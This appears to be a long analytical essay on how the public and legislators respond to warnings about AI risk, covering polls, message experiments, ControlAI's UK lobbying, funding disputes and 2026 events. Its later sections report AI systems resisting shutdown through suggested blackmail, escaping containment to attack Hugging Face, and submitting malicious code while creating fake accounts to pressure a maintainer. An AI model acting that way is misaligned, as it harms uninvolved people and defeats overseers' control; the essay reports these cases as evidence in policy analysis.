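Far more people express concern about AI than rank it among their top issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' leading priorities in late October. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, reports that half of registered voters called the economy extremely important and half said the same of healthcare. In another AP-NORC survey, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs ranked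 well ahead of AI.

These results are compatible because AP-NORC's September question was about what the government should prioritize in its approach to AI. Someone could call human control extremely important and never think about AI when choosing a candidate. Voters who did think about it might not have known whom to choose, since 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

A survey of about 5,600 US adults by the research group Rethink Priorities in early 2025 shows the same gap within one set of respondents. On average, they agreed that AI poses significant danger, rating their agreement 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3. But 56% said they worried about AI's effects "only a little bit" or "not at all."

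People also worry more about jobs in general than about their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that in September 2026, only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. By Olson's logic, people who expect others to lose their jobs have little reason to organize.

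### Eighteen messages in competition

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

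Each of the 1,063 people answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. Together, they saw each message about 3,500 times. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. It prevents people from rating every message highly, because they also have to choose a least compelling one each time.

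The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least" choices from its "most" choices and divide by the number of times people saw it. A message that people saw 3,500 times, and picked as the most compelling 1,400 times and the least compelling 500 times, would score 900 divided by 3,500, or about +0.26. Every question produces one "most" and one "least" choice, so the choices cancel out across all the messages, and some message has to score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

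Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk ranked last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

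Each theme had only three messages, so one badly received message could pull down the whole theme. Without "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", the mental health theme would have averaged zero. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect how well the researchers wrote each message.

The results support a strategy that several of the researchers' own organizations favor. This doesn't make the data wrong, but the researchers also chose the themes and wrote the messages. They asked people what would move them but did not observe what people did. Because the scores are relative, they show that extinction ranked below the other themes, but they don't show that a warning about extinction would fail by itself.

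None of the themes described gradual disempowerment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is hard to hold people's attention with "diffuse, long-term threats", but their test doesn't establish this. Extinction scored low, yet it differs from the other themes in several ways, such as how strange and frightening it is, so its score can't show that slowness or diffuseness was the problem.

They offer three psychological reasons for the result, but concede they have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. The first two seem less of an obstacle to a warning about gradual disempowerment, which need not involve anyone's death or an explosion in AI capabilities. Whether the third is an obstacle depends on how campaigners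 tell the story. People can relate more easily to a story about a graduate who can't find a first job than to one about labor's share of national income.

In earlier research by Trippenbach and colleagues, some people also seemed to think in these terms already. Focus group participants often talked about respect and being replaceable, and they saw technological change as something that happened to them. One group of politically active respondents, whom the researchers call World Guardians, worried about AI making decisions in war (57%) and in politics (54%). These people might respond to a warning about lost influence, but the message test did not include one.

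Warnings about jobs may not always mobilize people most. In a British trial that Social Change Lab ran in 2026, warnings about environmental harms were the most mobilizing, and warnings about extinction were again the least.

### Forecasts and speeches about jobs

A warning about jobs may not change what people want governments to do, even when jobs are the most compelling subject. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast.

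Taken together, the forecasts slightly raised worry about unemployment, but they hardly changed people's support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies. UC Merced gives two accounts of how the date mattered. In one, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious. In the other, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date may have seemed more believable. If so, campaigners warning about a slow harm have an advantage, because they don't have to ask people to accept a date that sounds absurd. But AI has improved a lot since March 2024, and people might now find early dates easier to believe.

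Fear for one's own job seems to matter more than a general forecast. *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Golin and Rauh, found that workers' estimates of their own chance of losing a job to automation affect their policy preferences. A general forecast may have little effect because readers assume it applies to other people.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, conducted with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read nothing.

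About two-thirds of people in the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and made people much more likely to mention job losses as a reason, but it did not give them a clear idea of what the government should do. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education.

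The researchers then invited people to choose among three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic statement reduced it by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but the result for the pessimistic statement doesn't support that conclusion for campaigns that issue only warnings. Advocates who present both the benefits and the dangers of AI may lose some supporters.

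Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. To sign, people had to wait until the end of the survey and follow a link to another website, which must have deterred some of them. Even so, the gap between intention and action is a reason for caution about the Seismic test, where people only chose between messages.

The effects on policy views had also disappeared when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later. Much had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. Still, a warning that people hear once will probably not sustain a campaign about a harm that takes decades.

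Warnings may work better when they show people what AI can do in their own occupation. In an experiment by Anelli and co-authors, cited by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their job. The videos changed support for measures that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The difference matters for gradual disempowerment because redistribution alone would leave people dependent on the government that pays them.

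### A warning that may discourage people

Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs found that expecting AI to replace workers may make people less willing to take part in politics, in a study published in *PNAS* in January 2026. They began with survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, according to the University of Vienna, where two of them work. In most of these countries, the most common view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in political discussion and civic life.

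That pattern could have other explanations. For example, someone who has lost faith in politics may also expect the worst from technology. The researchers therefore ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Some participants read about a future where AI replaces human labor, and others read about one where it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically on AI.

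This is a particular problem for warnings about gradual disempowerment, because people need to use their influence while they still have it, and hearing that they are about to lose it might persuade them that trying is pointless. A campaign could then speed up the loss it was warning about. Warnings about extinction might also discourage people, but a group that lobbies ministers about extinction depends less on the public than one that asks citizens to defend their own role.

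The danger is easy to overstate. The experiments compared a replacement story with a job-creation story, so part of the difference may come from the job-creation story's positive effect. Lower trust in institutions can also lead people to demand better ones, although the drop in willingness to engage is evidence against that here. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement did not make people less willing to sign a petition.

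The difference may have arisen because the invented politician promised to do something about the problem. Nobody has shown this, because the two studies also differed in their countries, texts and measures of engagement. But it fits the advice of Granulo and his co-authors to tell people that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work, though their experiments did not test whether adding such a line would restore people's willingness to take part. Evitable's slogan conveys a message of this kind by calling AI a political choice.

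### AI in the tax office

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came closer to testing a warning about slow loss of control. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain to read about three government tasks: processing tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. For each task, people read one of five versions:

- human officials do the work;
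- AI does it, with benefits such as greater efficiency;
- AI brings the same benefits, but the government comes to depend on it and loses human expertise;
- AI brings the same benefits, but people can't fully challenge its decisions;
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can see clearly how it reaches its decisions.

The version that mentioned only benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success," because early improvements can hide a growing problem.

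The pattern is a problem for fire-alarm oversight, which relies on people to complain. If a benefits office becomes faster and more accurate, people may trust it more and complain less, even as they feel they are losing control over decisions. A minister who judged the system by the number of complaints would conclude that it was working.

The version about dependence had a much larger effect. The average score for loss of control rose from 4.14 with human officials to 5.43, and the share of people above the middle of the scale rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. Trust in government fell below its level with human officials, even though the text still described AI's benefits. Across the three versions that described a drawback, 65.6% to 70.5% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

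Some of this was almost bound to happen, because agreeing that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" is not far from repeating what people had just read, that the government was losing its human expertise. They also couldn't move to the next page for 30 seconds, a condition no campaigner can impose. Their wish for less AI is better evidence. It shows that a description of slow dependence can change what people want from the state, at least for a few minutes, even if it includes no disaster or job loss.

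### A test of sudden against gradual

None of these experiments compares a sudden AI takeover with slow loss of control. The Seismic test included extinction but no gradual version of it. Wuttke and colleagues compared slow dependence with the work of human officials. A campaigner who claims one warning moves people more than the other is therefore relying on indirect evidence.

To separate the effect of speed from the effect of death, an experiment would need four texts, covering sudden and slow versions of both a deadly outcome and one that people survive. A typical takeover story is sudden and ends in death, while a typical disempowerment story is slow and leaves people alive. If researchers tested only those two and the takeover story moved people more, they couldn't tell whether speed or death made the difference.

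| | People survive but permanently lose their influence | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | AI systems seize control of governments in one week in 2055 | AI systems kill everyone in one week in 2055 |
| Gradual | People hand over work and decisions year by year, and by 2055 they can't take them back | The same process continues until, in 2055, the last people can't secure what they need to live |

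Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of the four warnings or a text about something unrelated. The warnings should have the same length, the same experts behind them and the same stated probability. Each should exist in several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy sentence. Given the Vienna findings, all four should end with the same remark on whether citizens can still change the outcome.

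Besides worry, the survey would need to measure how respondents rank AI against issues such as health care, and what they think of two kinds of remedy. One would stop companies from developing more powerful AI, and the other would limit how employers and government offices use the AI they already have. Researchers should then offer respondents a chance to email their representative and record which of them do. A second survey two months later would show whether any effect lasted.

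Such a test would need many participants because few people act. Suppose 3% of the comparison group sent the email, about the share who signed a petition in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group, or 7,500 in total. Detecting a rise to 4% would take about 5,300 per group.

A large advocacy group could afford to recruit 7,500 people. In a funding proposal for message experiments in the United States and Britain, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each. At that price, 7,500 people would cost about $62,000, before salaries.

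The most useful result would be for the sudden versions to produce more emails and the gradual ones to produce more support for limits on existing AI. Groups would then have to choose between more supporters and supporters who agreed with them about the remedy.

### Leading with concrete harms

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigns begin with harms people already recognize, such as threats to jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. They compare this with environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became one policy agenda. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections. Those measures would also help against catastrophic risks.

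Trippenbach and colleagues admit that broader rules might not follow. Legislators could pass only age limits on chatbots, or companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They expect broader rules only if advocates keep presenting each harm as a sign of a larger problem.

The evidence supports part of the proposal. Concrete messages did better in the Seismic test, and worrying about one AI risk doesn't seem to make people worry less about others. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people who worried about bias and privacy also tended to think AI was dangerous, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no distraction effect. A group can therefore start with jobs and move on to loss of control without asking its audience to choose between them.

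It is less clear whether people who join over jobs will support measures against disempowerment. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job loss, including his own. A government could offer him retraining or a monthly payment. If he accepted, his complaint would be resolved, but he would have no more bargaining power than before. Every concrete harm can tempt people to settle for a similarly narrow remedy. Jones found in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) that about 70% of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and 48% of Americans strongly oppose one. A company can satisfy local opponents by building elsewhere.

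Concern about jobs may not become political. In the Seismic focus groups, people cared deeply about work but often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Trippenbach and colleagues report this alongside the high scores for jobs messages. It weakens the case for relying on those messages, because someone can take a warning about AI seriously and respond by signing up for a course, which puts no pressure on legislators.

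The broader rules that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for would also do more to prevent catastrophes than disempowerment, since a model that passes every safety test can still replace people. Campaigners can reduce this problem by demanding influence as well as income. A group that begins with jobs could first ask for workers to have a say in how their employer uses AI, as the AFL-CIO's institute did, and then ask for compensation. The large majority who want both human control and protection for workers might accept that combination. However, "human control" could mean anything from an off switch to an elected government, and AP-NORC's question did not distinguish between them.

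Campaigners may do even better to start with government decisions than with jobs. A benefit claim or a bail hearing is as concrete as a layoff, and the harm in Wuttke and colleagues' text about dependence is a small case of gradual disempowerment, so campaigners would not have to lead people from one issue to another. The evidence is a single British experiment that measured opinions, not actions. But a campaign about unread case files could appeal to a minister, who could order officials to read them.

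## Who believes the alarm-raisers, 2023 to 2026

People judge a warning partly by who gives it, especially when they can't check it themselves. A legislator who has never trained an AI model may be unable to assess a claim about superintelligence, but can still consider the expertise of the person making it, their independence (whether they would gain money, power or attention from being believed), and their track record with earlier warnings.

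People who warn about AI may lack expertise or have something to gain from being believed. The head of an AI company has expertise but may profit from rules that burden smaller rivals, while a retired teacher who marches with PauseAI has nothing to gain but no special knowledge. Advocacy groups therefore cite experts. ControlAI quotes the 2023 extinction statement on its campaign page and names among the signatories Bengio, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom it calls the world's three most-cited AI researchers, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads' signatures make the warning harder to dismiss as ignorance, but they also raise the question of why these executives are still building what they warned about.

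### Whom the public trusts on AI

Americans tend to trust independent experts more than companies or politicians to make decisions about AI. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026, 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all.

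Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts from outside government and the industry were the choice of 48%, while a third chose a new federal agency, 21% chose AI companies, and 17% trusted none of the options. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

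Companies do better in polls that don't offer independent experts as a choice. Fox News reported that voters split almost evenly over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Most of the rest chose the president or no regulation. But in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 59% distrusted companies on AI and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

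None of these pollsters reported a result for an advocacy group by name. The nearest question comes from a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists among the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety. The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 69% would most trust AI researchers or international bodies. That figure combines university and nonprofit researchers, so it can't show how many people trust nonprofits. The phrase "AI researchers at nonprofits" also describes a scientist at the Center for AI Safety much better than a ControlAI lobbyist or a PauseAI volunteer.

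One in five people in that survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Bryson Gillette found that the share was 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. So some of the people most likely to agree with the groups' warnings also distrust anyone who offers guidance.

### Briefings in the UK Parliament

The statements lawmakers are willing to sign are some evidence of what they believe, and ControlAI has the longest record of asking for their signatures. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. In all but 14, she briefed parliamentarians in person and not just their staff. The group began with no contacts in Parliament. Several members and staffers who saw its campaign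 statement predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction."

According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 politicians had signed by May 5, 2026. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it, about 48% signed. The rate would probably be lower among politicians who declined to meet.

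The same analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. Its two writers disclose that they belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. The ranking also depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. In the House of Commons alone, ControlAI had signed up about 47 members in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign in the comparison, won the support of 192 in five and a half years, also about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in one year. Both campaigns worked on familiar issues, though, while ControlAI had only about three people lobbying for a cause that many members had never heard of.

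Signing ControlAI's statement also commits a politician to less than the headline number of signatories implies, because a politician could sign it without personally thinking extinction likely. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. They say that specialized AI helps growth and public services, but that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

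Supporters have their own reasons too. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote in his endorsement for ControlAI that "control must come first." Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that AI companies were racing toward something they admitted could threaten humanity's existence. She also worried that Britain was falling behind in AI and relied completely on American and Chinese models. For her, success would include serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence.

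ControlAI's supporters have since made more demanding commitments. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

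Ministers, who could adopt such a ban, have met with the industry far more often than with ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry or other pro-AI organizations from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers did not necessarily turn ControlAI away, since it had mostly approached backbenchers, and they could have met companies for many reasons unrelated to safety. Still, ControlAI has won most of its support from legislators who don't run the government.

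Other legislatures have also listened. Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Its work also led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where the witnesses included Krueger, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Committees invite witnesses they think are worth hearing, including some they disagree with.

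García Martínez thinks she earned trust mostly by admitting what she didn't know and giving every party the same message. But one convinced member interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

### Who pays for the warnings

Opponents of the safety groups often point first to their funding. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The article lists Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among the movement's most influential donors. Much of the safety movement's early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good. David Sacks, a former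 White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI.

By Olson's logic, a cause that benefits everyone a little will rarely attract many small donations, so a few rich people with unusual priorities are likely to pay for it. This concentration can still do harm, because a group that depends on two or three donors has reason to work on the dangers that worry them. For most of the decade, the main one was extinction. A group that wanted to campaign about unread benefit files might have found it harder to raise money.

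Groups have also paid other people to spread their message. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, the YouTube channel of science educator Hank Green, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. Green told the newspaper that he wanted to give viewers a variety of opinions but personally leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His audience may trust him because he seems independent, so a sponsored episode is weaker evidence of belief than it looks.

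In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure, to look into the funding of nonprofits that had criticized it. It subpoenaed several of them for documents. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for private messages about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin denied that Musk had any part in Encode's work.

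OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether a rival was paying its critics, but it is much less clear why it needed messages about a California safety bill to find out. Finding a lawyer and searching records is a burden for a small nonprofit even if the suspicion is false, and other groups may decide that criticizing the company isn't worth the trouble.

### Too close to the companies?

Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in the company early. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump therefore accuse safety groups of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. The company's election spending has made the accusation easier to repeat.

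Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticizes its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI labs. Anthropic says every AI company needs more scrutiny, including itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and Anthropic withheld its support until legislators had weakened the bill. The companies would have had little reason to do this if they had expected the bill to protect them from competition. ControlAI and PauseAI want a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic's research as well as its competitors'. The accusation that advocates are helping the labs has more force when applied to disclosure laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and could easily afford to obey.

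Some people inside the movement worry about the same relationships for a different reason. Kokotajlo thinks many advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. In a 2024 survey of 17 AI safety experts, described by Transformer, the researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change having founded the three largest oil companies. An outsider would think something had gone wrong. Another respondent, Richard Ngo, observed that outsiders can't easily tell a sincere motive from a bid for power when both lead to the same behavior.

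### A small circle and its predictions

Several of those 17 experts also named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the field's biggest mistakes. Few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles, although women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to Seismic research that Transformer cites. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to explain AI risk, said most people's reaction to the safety community was "Who are you guys?" Singh grew up in India, and he asked how people in the field could know what someone like him feels.

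Anton Leicht considers expert credibility one of the movement's strongest assets, along with the public's vague support for regulation, and fears that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. Advocates have gained support beyond a small circle anyway. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute points out that the declaration of March 2026 was endorsed by Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders, who are unlikely to be seen as members of the same clique.

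Predictions of extinction are a harder problem, because nobody would be left to confirm them. If humanity survives, a believer can say that the danger hasn't arrived yet or that the warnings worked. Cameron and Gordon's work on alarms suggests that this is a serious weakness, since opponents can most easily dismiss information that the audience can't verify. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger, though it doesn't cite a survey.

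Advocates can reply that people can test some implications of their argument before any AI system is powerful enough to cause a global disaster. If companies can't reliably control what they build, researchers should see some less powerful systems deceive their users, resist shutdown or get out of test environments. Researchers have recorded all of these behaviors, at least in experiments.

How communicators describe such results affects whether people keep believing those communicators. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. But a viewer who later learned that the chatbot had acted only in a contrived test might be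 slower to believe the next warning.

### Violence and the groups' reputation

In the early hours of April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found in his bag a document listing AI executives' home addresses. Transformer reports that he had written about extinction risk on Substack and had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

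PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers." Anyone can join a public chat server, so the 34 messages are weak evidence about PauseAI. The more serious criticism is that someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is the lesser evil. Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change did not lead to the attacks on oil executives that this reasoning would predict. It also notes that people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users unconnected to the field cheered it.

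An earlier episode of this kind occurred in November 2025, when a co-founder of Stop AI disappeared. By the group's account, he had assaulted another member and given colleagues reason to fear that he had abandoned nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and alerted the police. The group had acted responsibly, but people who knew it only from the news now associated it with the lockdown of OpenAI's offices.

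The Center for AI Safety had already parted with John Sherman, a video producer, a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement. The Center's best-known publication was a one-sentence statement, and it had presumably hired Sherman partly because he spoke vividly. Clips then surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down." The Center said that statements with such connotations didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk.

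No poll directly measures how these events affected the groups' standing, but support for regulation does not seem to have fallen. Navigator Research found that the share of respondents who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Support might have risen more without the attack. The attack might also have hurt PauseAI without changing opinions about regulation, since most people probably don't connect the two.

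### What the incidents of 2026 confirmed

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face. The agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed, and by then the FBI already had a report of the incident. Berger told Ahmed that such dangers "should be front and center of all our discourse," and complained that she'd had to scroll a long way through her news to find the story.

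A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also went wrong that month when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person, the model attacked just as often. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often a customer's copy would behave this way. But when asked separately, the model often called such an attack harmful, which supports the claim that a model can know an action is harmful and take it anyway.

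The institute's discovery owed nothing to a public complaint. Its staff were routinely looking for dangerous behavior, which is police-patrol oversight.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Advocates can say that OpenAI briefly lost control of a model, and that the pause shows a leading company can stop work without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI can say that it acted as a responsible developer should, by noticing the problem, stopping and tightening its rules. We can't infer from either account whether a pause lasting years, such as PauseAI wants, would be possible, since a company risks much less by stopping for eleven days.

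On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to speaking out about safety. If the researchers are right, the case is evidence about OpenAI's management and supports warnings about companies policing themselves, but it doesn't show whether AI will escape control.

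These incidents improved the groups' track record on the limited claim that developers can't yet reliably contain their systems, but they don't confirm that superintelligence would kill everyone. Voters started to care more about AI in these months. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues that most needed the president's and Congress's attention rose from 7% in December 2025 to only 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in early October. News of the incidents may have contributed, as may the election campaign and the growing number of layoffs that companies blamed on AI.

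### Why slow erosion is harder to confirm

The victim of the Hugging Face attack had security staff and computer logs. When an employer stops hiring beginners, nobody has a comparable record of what happened to those beginners, and explanations other than AI are usually plausible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that advocates are right about companies losing control of AI. She thinks a serious escape within a year is 90% likely if they are right and 45% likely if they are wrong, because ordinary software fails too. If an escape happens in that year, she should raise her estimate from 20% to 33%, because an escape is twice as likely if the advocates are right.

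Now suppose she also gives gradual disempowerment a 20% chance of being under way. She thinks a year of weak hiring for beginners is 60% likely if it is and 50% likely if it isn't, because high interest rates could have the same effect. After such a year she should raise her estimate only to 23%. It would take nearly four such years to persuade her as much as one escape did, and that assumes each year is separate evidence. If the same high interest rates explain all four, she has learned much less.

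The groups could also lose the credibility they gained from the escapes if they repeat the warning while wages rise and public offices work faster.

### Economists, unions and statisticians

Economists, unions or official statisticians might be more convincing than AI safety groups when warning about gradual disempowerment. None of the surveys above reports how much Americans would trust any of the three on AI, so the case for each rests mainly on expertise, independence and track record.

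Economists know how to separate the effect of AI on hiring from that of interest rates, and most have no stake in a ban on superintelligence. Their record on slow harms is mixed. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the careful research that convinced many economists of the lasting damage to American factory towns appeared only in 2013, after the jobs had gone. Economists also disagree about AI, as McKinsey's optimistic forecast and the estimate of missing white-collar jobs show. Their usual measures cover wages and employment better than control over decisions.

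Unions have first-hand knowledge that economists and AI researchers lack. A caseworker knows whether anyone in the office still opens the files, and a legislator can check her account by visiting. But unions exist to protect their members' jobs, so they are likely to report automation that eliminates jobs and to overlook automation that helps their members. Cameron and Gordon describe the same bias in students, who complain only about grades that are too low. A union would therefore be credible about what is happening in one workplace but less convincing about whether the whole country is losing control.

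Official statisticians could do the most to supply a track record, because they ask the same questions every year and aren't campaigning for anything. But the public may not trust them more for it. In a November 2025 survey of 1,501 adults, only 31% said they trusted information from the US government, while 37% trusted AI searches, according to Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*. People might well answer differently about an employment survey than about the government in general. But in August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. A government embarrassed by a measure of how much its own offices depend on AI could react the same way. Publishing the underlying data would let university researchers, whom the public trusts more,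 repeat the calculation.

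## The 2026 elections and the broader movement against AI

Unions, climate groups and people living near planned data centers all campaigned against AI in 2026, mostly over harms they could already point to. Members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May for stronger AI protections, higher pay and affordable health care (Smith, 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four on the November ballot.

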